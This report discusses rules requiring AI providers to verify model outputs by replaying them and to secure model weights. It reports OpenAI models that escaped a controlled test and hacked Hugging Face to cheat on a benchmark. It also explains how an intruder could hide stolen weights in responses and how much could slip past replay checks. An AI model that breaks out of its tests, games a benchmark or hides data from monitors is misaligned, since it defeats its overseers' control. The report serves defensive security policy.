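# Requiring AI Providers to Verify Model Outputs and Secure Model Weights

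## What output verification and weight security are

Companies that sell access to large language models run the models on servers and send customers the text they produce. Output verification means checking that this text came from the stated model, run correctly. Weight security means protecting the model itself, a very large file of numbers, from theft. A statute, a licence or a purchasing contract could require either or both. Developers already practise weight security in some form, but output verification is still mainly a research proposal, and whether anyone should require it remains an open question.

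### How a served model produces text

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The US policy research organisation RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes of storage. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, and an inference server is the machine that does this with the weights loaded.

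When a customer's prompt arrives, the server splits it into tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word (three English words make about four tokens). It then computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the model's vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. The server draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the response is complete.

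The draw is less random than it looks, because a recorded number, called the seed, determines it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method. The seed yields a number between 0 and 1, and the server adds up the token probabilities in order, picking the token that takes the total past that number. Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and the candidates are "late" (0.6), "full" (0.3) and "empty" (0.1). If the seed yields 0.72, the server picks "full", because "late" brings the total only to 0.6 and "full" brings it to 0.9. It will pick "full" every time the seed and probabilities are the same.

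But the probabilities themselves can vary slightly between runs, because processors round their results and the order in which they add numbers depends partly on how busy the server is. If the seed had yielded 0.6001, a rounding difference that moved "late" from 0.6000 to 0.6002 would have changed the word. An innocent difference like this is called a benign mismatch. One changed word also changes everything after it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a model set to always take its top-scoring token still gave 80 different responses to one prompt over 1,000 runs. But they found that over 98% of tokens match when a trusted machine recomputes each one from the text that actually came before it. Their method of output verification depends on this high match rate.

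### Three questions about an output

An output check can help establish whether the promised model produced the text, whether the computation ran correctly, and whether the text carries hidden data. Each question involves a different suspect and a different person who needs the answer.

Doubts about whether a provider is running the model it promised are mostly commercial. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on testing models from the outside, describes a customer who pays an inference provider, a company that runs a model for customers whether or not it developed the model. The provider may deliver what it advertised, or it may quietly serve a compressed version, a cheaper model, or a mixture. Such substitutions save money, and according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving that a commercial service ran the model it sold, nobody can detect rare ones from the visible text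 alone. Discrepancies like these may already be common. Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot AI's evaluations of companies serving its Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of how the model called external tools. Those vendors' customers were getting a different service from the reference version, though the scores don't show whether the vendors were cheating or careless.

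Errors caused by carelessness or bad luck also affect developers running their own models. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that prevented the most likely tokens from being selected and went undetected for weeks. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in responses to English prompts, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug involved no theft or fraud, and the provider itself had the most to gain from verifying the outputs.

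An intruder who has taken control of an inference server can hide data, including pieces of the weights, in responses that read normally, and an accomplice outside can recover it. Hiding data this way is called steganography. In this case the provider is the victim, and its honest customers may notice nothing.

A check that answers one of these questions may not answer another. Under some schemes, the provider records traces of the model's internal calculations alongside the text. Karvonen and colleagues object that the traces show only that the model *could* have processed those words, not that its own sampling chose them. Such traces might satisfy a customer who fears being served a cheaper model, but they would be of little use to a security team looking for a smuggled message. A replay, which recomputes a logged response on a trusted machine with the same model, input and seed, provides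 evidence on all three questions. After an alarm, though, somebody still has to find out whether a bug or an attacker caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues define a correct output by a specification that lists the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. Output verification checks a response against that specification and does not check whether the response is true. If a model invents a court ruling, a faithful rerun will produce the same invention, and the response will pass. A lawmaker concerned that chatbots get things wrong needs a different policy.

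A watermark is a pattern that a developer puts into text so that a detector can later recognise the text as AI-made. It often carries a single bit of information, present or absent. Output verification has a different purpose, because the verifier already knows that a machine wrote the text and wants to know which model did and how. The techniques are still related, and Rinberg and colleagues place watermarking and steganography on one spectrum according to how much information the text secretly holds.

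### Why the two duties meet

Stealing weights is attractive because training a model is expensive and running one is cheap. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens. A thief avoids the cost of training and any monitoring or restrictions the developer had placed on the model's use. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Output verification does not address most of them, because it concerns only one route for weight exfiltration, which means moving a copy of the weights out of the systems meant to hold them.

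Model weights are large, which helps the defender. An egress limit caps how much data may leave the systems that hold them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model outputs, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put preliminary controls of this kind in place. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even after otherwise significantly compromising its systems.

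A single response is tiny compared with a terabyte of weights, but a busy service sends many responses and can't stop sending them while it operates. Rinberg and colleagues consider a 1 TB model with traffic of about 1,000 GB a day. (Their paper prints the unit as "Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the calculation works only in gigabytes.) If an attacker could fill all of that traffic with stolen data, they could steal the whole model in about one day. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, with their checks in place, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic without detection. That is under 5 GB a day, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

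The one-day figure is a worst case. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early and detailed argument for egress limits, notes that an attacker could probably not use most of the outgoing data, since users would notice if their answers turned strange. This reduces the benefit of verification. If the risk of complaints already limited a thief to a tenth of the traffic, the theft would take ten days without verification and 200 days with it, a slowdown by a factor of 20 rather than 200. That would still be worth having, because it would leave much more time to discover the intruder.

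A provider could try to set the egress limit low enough to make hidden data harmless. For one of its higher security levels, RAND suggested a yearly cap of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. For the 1 TB model that is 50 GB, which the service in the illustration sends out in 72 minutes. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use, while others said they would be ineffective and would ruin legitimate use.

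Much depends on how popular the model is. Redwood Research guessed that the data a top model's servers emit over its lifetime would exceed the model's size by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and called this ratio the main uncertainty in its proposal. In the illustration, a year of traffic is 365 times the model's size. Compression can narrow the gap, because text compresses much more than weights do. Even so, Redwood Research gave only about a 25% chance that egress limits could cheaply force a thief to break into the building.

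A model's responses have to leave the server, and their volume is too great for a cap alone to be reassuring. Checking the responses can shrink the share of that volume a thief can use, but not to zero. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a detector that adds up weak evidence across many responses, and some of the slowest leaks still escaped it over 250 responses. They note that leaks this slow might take too long to steal a whole model but could still steal a small secret. The weights' size helps protect them, but it does not protect everything else on the server.

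### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security usually borrow a scale that RAND drew up after interviewing some thirty specialists. Each level names the attackers a system should withstand:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional but opportunistic attacks, those that involve moderate effort or no particular target.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
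- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

The levels are cumulative, and RAND suggested a set of measures for each. It said these were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a contract that simply requires "SL4" may not be specific enough. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Rinberg and colleagues present their checks mainly as a way to move from SL3 to SL4.

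RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the know-how behind AI systems. Egress limits can't protect some of this know-how, because a person can pass it on in a brief conversation.

### Who is involved

The developer trains the model and usually owns the weights, the cloud host owns the machines and the building, and the inference provider runs the service. One company can fill all three roles, or three companies can split them. When a developer publishes its weights, many unrelated providers may serve the same model. The customer pays for the outputs, sometimes through an intermediary that chooses a provider for each request. An auditor inspects the service on behalf of customers or the state, and a regulator sets the rules and penalises breaches.

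These parties differ in whom or what they distrust. A customer worried about substitution distrusts the provider and will want someone else to check the outputs. A provider worried about theft distrusts its own inference servers, so in Rinberg and colleagues' design it replays a random sample of responses on a dedicated, isolated verification server. That arrangement suits the provider, but a regulator would have to take the provider's word for the results.

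*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, notes that a statistical audit can confirm a model's identity only if the auditor has the genuine weights to compare against. An outside auditor of a closed model doesn't have them and can only compare the service with its own past behaviour. Giving the auditor the weights would solve this but create another copy to secure. The design goals of *FlashProve-Next* include a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor without learning anything about the weights or even the number of layers in the model.

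Research has moved quickly since late 2025, though mostly at modest scale. Karvonen and colleagues released a working integration with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Rinberg and colleagues ran their experiments on open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters (individual weights), and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four open models, the largest with 32 billion. All three papers have a co-author at Anthropic, so at least one leading developer is interested. Rinberg and colleagues also thank an adviser for practical insights from implementing their scheme in real-world settings, but they don't say where. None of the three papers documents such checks running on the live traffic of a frontier model.

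## Whether a rule is needed and whom it should cover

The arguments for a mandate don't support both duties equally, because developers already protect their weights to some degree, while output verification is still mostly research. A lawmaker could reasonably require only one.

### The case for a mandate

A developer whose weights are stolen bears only part of the cost. It loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, but if the thief uses the model to break into banks, the banks and their customers lose money too. The developer has little commercial reason to consider their losses, so it will probably spend too little on security. Those losses could be large. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI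 companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Someone who stole a model capable of such discoveries could harm people who had never dealt with its developer.

Good security can also slow a developer down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that both companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten controls on suppliers and restrict what employees can access. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that such measures could delay improvements to the models. If only one company adopted them, it might fall behind its rivals. A mandate would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against foreign competitors.

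*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven US security regimes in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Their belief doesn't prove that AI developers are spending too little on security.

In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that RAND had assessed security at OpenAI and Anthropic as at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But as Faisal points out, Anthropic had conceded much the same in its August risk report. It said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws,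 and that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. This admission is better evidence than the disputed assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concluded that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Customers can't see which model served them, so a provider can undercut an honest competitor by secretly substituting a cheaper model. This argument for verification is separate from concerns about theft, and it applies equally to models whose weights anyone can download.

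### The case against

Developers already know that their weights are valuable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found weight security measures in 11 of the 12 policies that companies had published. These policies are voluntary, and the companies can revise them. The argument about third parties, that developers will stop spending when further protection no longer pays for itself, also still applies.

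Thieves can also get the weights through development environments, stolen backups and side channels (clues that leak from a computer's physical behaviour, such as its timing), as Rinberg and colleagues mention. If one of these routes is easier, a thief will never encounter the output check. That may well be true today, because Rinberg and colleagues designed their checks mainly to help a provider move from SL3 to SL4, and Rosen says the two leading laboratories aren't fully at SL3. Those laboratories would probably do more good by spending their next dollar on ordinary security. This objection weakens as providers close the other routes, because a provider can lock away its backups but can't stop sending text to customers.

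A rule could also lock in a technique that is still changing. In 2025 Rinberg and colleagues published a method that sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it on four models, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. They had to choose this policy themselves because the original paper left it to whoever deployed the method. The alarm went off in at least 98% of the 250-response streams of honest traffic, and in none of the streams carrying one kind of simulated leak. The method Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed caught every stream with that leak and raised no false alarms, but it missed many stealthier leaks. It also needs separate calibration for each deployment, since mismatches in honest traffic were roughly three to four times as common on two of the models as on the other two.

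A statute that combined the 2025 thresholds with this alarm policy would have caused almost constant false alarms. Legislators could instead state the goal and leave the numbers to a technical standard that engineers can revise. Such a law would be harder to enforce, because a provider could argue about whether its method meets the goal, but that seems the better risk while the methods are changing this quickly.

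Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm US competitiveness. A start-up serving a public model from a few rented machines has no secret weights to lose, but an isolated verification server might take up a noticeable part of its budget.

These objections do little to weaken the case for requiring weight security at the few companies whose models would be dangerous if stolen. The case for requiring all providers to verify outputs is weaker. As a defence against theft, verification makes sense only where a provider's other security is already good and it sends out enough text for a thief to hide a model's weights in.

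### What thieves have taken so far

People have leaked model weights before. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Both developers had given the files to outsiders, so the leakers did not need to smuggle the weights out by hiding them in a model's responses.

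Other intruders have breached AI companies but, as far as anyone has disclosed, did not reach the weights. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) describes a breach of an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology. The intruder took details of how the company designed its systems.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned that outsiders had been using Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, apparently about the same episode, says the users drew on information from a hack of Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. Nobody took the model's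 weights, and Anthropic contained the intrusion within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could not have done so if the users had obtained a copy of the weights.

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

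No one has reported weights hidden in model outputs in any of these cases. This is some evidence that other ways of stealing weights are easier, but less than it might seem, because known thefts tend to be the ones that were easiest to notice. A provider that doesn't replay its responses has little chance of noticing data hidden in them.

### Copying a model through its genuine outputs

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Developers often use it legitimately on their own models, but a rival can collect the outputs it needs by opening customer accounts and asking a large number of questions.

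In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, often through intermediaries that concealed who was asking. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month against people associated with Moonshot AI, one of the six, but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

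Distillation would pass every output check, because the stated model produced each response and the server ran it correctly. An egress limit would hardly help either, since ten billion tokens is about 40 GB of text, which a service sending out 1,000 GB a day transmits in an hour. Providers have to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use instead.

The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers, which could conflict with an output-verification rule. If the provider replayed an altered response with its usual settings, the result would not match, raising a false alarm. The provider could avoid this by logging the altered settings, but if it also had to disclose them to the customer, it would warn the distiller. A rule would have to let providers keep such changes secret from customers but require them to show the changes to an auditor, because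 otherwise a provider could excuse any substitution as a defence against copying.

Distillation reduces the benefit of protecting weights, since a rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights. But the rival gets an imitation, and it can only imitate a model that it can query.

### Four kinds of service

A developer that serves its own closed model should have to secure the weights, because they are worth stealing. It can also replay its own responses without giving anyone another copy of the weights, so output verification makes sense as part of its weight security once its traffic is heavy enough. The developer may benefit in other ways too, since Rinberg and colleagues note that nearly identical systems can detect attacks and ordinary failures. Customers gain less, because they have to trust the developer's report of the results.

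The duty to secure model weights should bind anyone who holds a copy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate models in use, stresses that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it. When a cloud host serves a developer's closed model, the weights sit on machines that the developer doesn't own. A rule that named only developers would miss the company best placed to protect those machines.

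Output verification suits this arrangement particularly well. The developer already has the genuine weights and doesn't control the host's servers, so it can check the host's work without sharing the model with a third party. Privacy is the main difficulty. To replay a response, the developer needs the customer's prompt, which the customer may have agreed to share only with the host. The companies could put the verification server inside the host's data centre and let the developer see only the results, but they would need to agree on who controls the server.

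Requiring a provider to secure the weights of an open-weight model would achieve nothing, because they are already public. But the provider's customers can still pay for one model and receive another, so output verification makes sense as consumer protection. It is also easier than with a closed model because any auditor can download the reference weights. The provider could state exactly which model it serves and keep the records an auditor would need. Ansari warns that rules centred on large cloud companies would leave open-weight models running elsewhere ungoverned. That gap would be serious if the rule were meant to prevent dangerous uses, but it matters little for consumer protection because people who run a model on their own computer aren't selling it to anyone.

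Developers need strong weight security for the models they use internally, because the most capable models may never go on sale. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model stronger than its public ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so theft may be the only way for a rival to get it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, argues for securing internal models first. Some developers already accept part of this reasoning. OpenAI's safety policy, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release them.

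Output verification is much less useful inside a company, where there are no paying customers to deceive and most of the text never leaves. Models that act as agents may still send data out, but a replay can miss the most worrying cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026). Hugging Face had already warned of a breach that exposed internal datasets and user credentials (ITPro, *An unprecedented cyber incident*). Nobody had tampered with the way OpenAI ran the models, so a faithful replay would presumably have reproduced their outputs, including the attack, and found no mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues likewise say that their scheme offers no defence if a model reveals its own weights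 as intended behaviour. Isolation and egress limits are better suited to these risks.

### Where to draw the boundary

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest boundary to apply. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and existing thresholds such as the EU's use it. But Ansari points out that these thresholds don't account for what happens when the model runs. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations might match one trained with $10^{26}$ if its operator lets it make many attempts at each problem or reason for longer. Ansari would keep training compute as a first screen but not rely on it alone.

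Capability tracks the danger more closely, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous to lose however little it cost to train. Nine of the 12 policies that METR compared set capability thresholds, but they define them differently. Microsoft's are qualitative, while xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on benchmark scores. The tests are also becoming less informative. Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident than before in its assessment of its stronger model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A regulator will struggle to prove that a model has crossed a threshold if the developer can't tell.

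Revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory with no products may have almost no revenue and still hold a model that several governments would like to steal. A revenue threshold works better for customer protection, because a larger business usually has more customers who could be misled.

The volume of text served limits how much a thief could take through outputs. If $V$ is the output in a year and $W$ is the size of the weights, a thief who filled every response with stolen data could take at most $V/W$ of the model that year. Suppose a rule required output checks only when $V/W$ exceeds one-tenth. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 68 million tokens a day. Below that threshold, stealing the whole model would take more than ten years, or more than two and a half if the thief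 first compressed it to a quarter of its size. Rinberg and colleagues note that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the thief finishes. $V$ has to include the output of every provider serving the same model, since a thief could collect pieces from several of them.

### A model scope clause

No single measure suits both duties, so this draft uses different ones for different purposes. The numbers are illustrative.

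> (a) Anyone who holds unpublished weights of a covered model must protect them to the required security level, whether or not they offer the model to others.
>
> (b) From a date that the regulator sets, anyone who sends outputs of such a model outside their organisation must verify a sample of them, or have the developer do so. This applies if the outputs sent out by all providers of the model in twelve months total more than one-tenth of the size of its weights.
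>
> (c) Anyone who sells access to a named model must state the version, numerical precision and settings they serve. If they earn more than $10 million a year from such sales, they must also keep the records needed to verify outputs. They need not tell customers about changes they make to counter suspected copying, but must log those changes for an auditor.
>
> A covered model is one whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, or one that the regulator has listed because evaluations show that it could cause severe harm. A modified version of a published model is covered only if the changes themselves add a capability that could cause severe harm.

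A large laboratory that sends out 1,000 GB a day from a covered 1 TB model would pass the volume threshold in under two and a half hours, so all three paragraphs would apply. A stronger model that it uses only internally would fall under (a) alone. If a cloud company also serves the public model, (a) binds that company directly, and the laboratory and the cloud company can decide who carries out the checks under (b). The delayed start for (b) gives both time to fix weaknesses that a thief would probably exploit first.

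A host with eight employees and $2 million in annual sales might serve an open-weight model. Because the weights are public, (a) and (b) don't apply, and under (c) the host only has to describe its service accurately. If it advertises full precision but serves a compressed version, it has broken the rule, and anyone with the public weights can look for evidence. If it adapts the model for a client's invoices and keeps the new weights private, the last sentence of the clause exempts it from the duties of a frontier laboratory. However, its customers get less protection than those of a larger host, because it doesn't have to keep the records that would make a check conclusive.

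The draft is weakest when a small laboratory trains a dangerous model using less compute than the threshold. The clause covers such a model only after the regulator has evaluated and listed it, and by then someone may already have stolen the weights.

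## Checking outputs by recomputing them

The most developed way to verify an output is to replay it. Rinberg and colleagues designed a replay system to limit how much stolen data can leave in ordinary responses. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that system, used nearly the same calculation to detect compressed models and software bugs. Both versions need a trusted copy of the weights.

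### How a replay works

In the system that Rinberg and colleagues describe, the provider does four things:

1. It logs every prompt and response, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and software.
2. It picks some of the logged responses at random. An intruder who could predict the choice would hide data only in responses that nobody was going to check.
3. On the isolated verification server, it runs a trusted copy of the model once over each chosen prompt and its finished response.
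4. It compares each token in the response with the one that the seed should have produced, and sends large discrepancies to its security team.

The verification server predicts each token from the preceding tokens that the customer received. If it instead wrote the response again from the beginning, one benign mismatch would change everything after it.

This also means that a replay takes less computing power than the original response. A model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the last, and the processor spends much of that time fetching data from memory. When the text already exists, the processor can work on all the positions at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times for short texts and more for long ones. A provider that replayed 1% of its responses would therefore need roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing power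 it uses to generate text. The saving applies only to the response, though. If a customer asks for a one-paragraph summary of a long report, the verification server has to read the whole report too, and the replay takes almost as much computing power as the original.

### One token, worked by hand

To find the token that the seed should have produced, the verification server has to repeat the random draw exactly. Both teams used vLLM, which doesn't draw tokens by adding up probabilities until they pass a random number. It uses the seed to generate a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds that number to the token's score, and picks the highest total:

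$$t = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $u_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the seed determines. The added term $g_i$, known as Gumbel noise, mostly falls between −1 and 3 but is occasionally much larger, which allows an unlikely token to be chosen. This procedure selects each token with the same probability as drawing from the probabilities directly.

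Suppose the text so far is "The train was" and the temperature is 1. The numbers below are invented, and the scores correspond to probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Token | Provider's score | Noise from the seed | Provider's total | Verifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 2.000 | −0.300 | 1.700 | 1.716 |
| full | 1.300 | 0.410 | 1.710 | 1.710 |
| empty | 0.200 | 0.900 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

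The provider sends "full", which scores 0.010 higher than "late". On the verification server, rounding raises the score for "late" from 2.000 to 2.016, putting it 0.006 ahead. That increase is about one rounding step in the 16-bit number format Karvonen and colleagues used. The two machines therefore disagree even though nobody has tampered with anything.

If an intruder had replaced "full" with "empty", the verifier's preferred token would have beaten the one sent by 0.616, a gap about a hundred times as large. The size of the gap is therefore much better evidence than the mismatch alone. Karvonen and colleagues use the gap as their score. It is zero when the tokens match, and they cap it so that one extreme value can't dominate the average.

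### Why honest replays differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the answer. A machine that kept three digits and added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would get 100, because it would round away each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and their order depends on the type of processor, the software, how many processors share the work, and how many other requests the server is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the other requests can even affect which part a token goes through.

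How often honest replays match therefore depends on the hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Almost every token matched when the provider and verifier used the same processor and software. The rate fell to 97% when the provider used an older processor, and to 95% when it used different software. For two smaller models, about 99% of tokens matched in every honest set-up. Their headline figure of over 98% is a fair summary, but the rate varies too much to be written into a rule as a constant.

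A provider has some control over this variation. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped the responses as a tree that branches where they diverged. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation. When they repeated the experiment with a smaller open model on their own equipment, only 0.2% did.

vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving models, now offer modes that are meant to make outputs repeatable. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, tested both while varying the number of simultaneous requests, the way the server divided up long prompts, and whether the model was generating text or reading it. Both modes still produced differences in the scores. The comparison between generating and reading is especially relevant, because a replay reads text that the original server generated. *Vosti*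 also introduces a system built to give identical scores, with speed comparable to production software when most of the work is generation. If providers adopted something like it, a checker could insist on an exact match. Until then, a rule that required one would fail honest providers.

### From a gap to a verdict

Rinberg and colleagues convert the gap into a likelihood, meaning the chance that the token would have won under the recorded seed if the scores contained small random errors. They estimate it by simulating errors in the scores of many competing tokens. Karvonen and colleagues give a simpler version, which is easier to work by hand:

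$$L = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap, $\sigma$ is the typical size of a rounding error, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the honest "full" in the example has a likelihood of 38%, and the intruder's "empty" practically zero. If the checker assumed $\sigma = 1$ instead, the likelihoods would be 50% for "full" and 27% for "empty", which would make them hard to tell apart. The right $\sigma$ depends on the provider's equipment, so the provider has to measure it.

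The checker flags any token whose likelihood falls below a threshold, $\tau$. To choose the threshold, the provider replays traffic it knows is honest. If 1% of those tokens score below $\tau$, the check will wrongly flag about 1% of honest tokens in normal use. A lower threshold reduces false flags but accepts more tokens, which gives an intruder more options.

In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible likelihood score, tied with many absurd alternatives. Any threshold low enough to accept those honest tokens would accept the absurd ones too.

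Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, which uses the model's ranking of the tokens before it adds noise. Most honestly generated tokens rank in the top 16 or so. A token that meets the likelihood threshold is "safe". One that fails it is "suspicious" if it ranks among the top $R$ tokens and "dangerous" if it doesn't. With a threshold of 1% and $R = 8$, "empty" would be suspicious, because it fails the likelihood threshold but still ranks in the top 8. The word "purple" in "The train was purple" would probably be dangerous. At any given threshold, adding the rank test reduced the false-positive rate, the amount an intruder could hide, or both.

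### How much a thief could still hide

Rinberg and colleagues did not try to guess which hiding technique an intruder would use. They counted the choices that would pass the check. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position $t$, a response of $\ell$ tokens can carry at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}$$

without a flag. If the checker would accept only one token, the intruder has no choice and can hide nothing. If it would accept two, as with "late" and "full" in the example, the choice between them can carry one bit. If it would accept any of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's vocabulary, the position can carry about 17.2 bits. When they calculate the total, the researchers also allow for flagged tokens. They count a suspicious token as $\log_2 R$ bits, or 3 bits when $R = 8$, and a dangerous one as the full 17.2.

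The formula shows why counting mismatches isn't enough. If a checker tolerated mismatches at 2% of positions without looking at which tokens they involved, an intruder could put any token in those positions and hide at least 0.34 bits per token on average. If the checker accepted only two candidates at each of those positions, the average would fall to 0.02 bits.

The limit applies to any hiding technique, even if the accomplice outside knows the seed, as long as the intruder can't tamper with the logs, the random choices or the verification server. A real thief would probably fall short of the limit, because reaching it requires exploiting every near-tie perfectly.

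Rinberg and colleagues also derive two stricter limits for systems that keep the seed secret from the accomplice, but one appears to contain a mistake. With the paper's own estimates, the limit that should be tightest comes out at 0.86 bits per token, while the one that should be weaker comes out at about 0.02. A drafter should rely on the general limit instead.

### What the experiment found

The researchers took 500 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and used four open models, with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, to generate responses of up to 500 tokens each. They then replayed the responses and counted the tokens that the checker would have accepted at each position. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the capacity available without checks, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. The 0.5% figure is a calculated ceiling based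 on ordinary prompts, and the experiment included no actual attack.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring all the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster, converts the result to about 0.1 bits per token. This allows a more careful estimate of how long a theft would take. At about four bytes of text per token, a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day produces 250 billion tokens, which could hide about 2.7 GB of stolen data. Stealing a 1 TB model would then take about a year, compared with two days without checks. Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of 200 days for the same service is therefore cautious.

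A much busier service would be less safe. The cluster proposal considers 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 bits per token, the hidden data would amount to 40 megabits a second, enough to take a 1 TB model in under three days. This case is extreme, with nearly 140 times as much text as the previous example, but it shows why a rule shouldn't simply require a 200-fold slowdown. The important measure is how much data a thief could take before the provider noticed, which depends on the traffic as well as the check.

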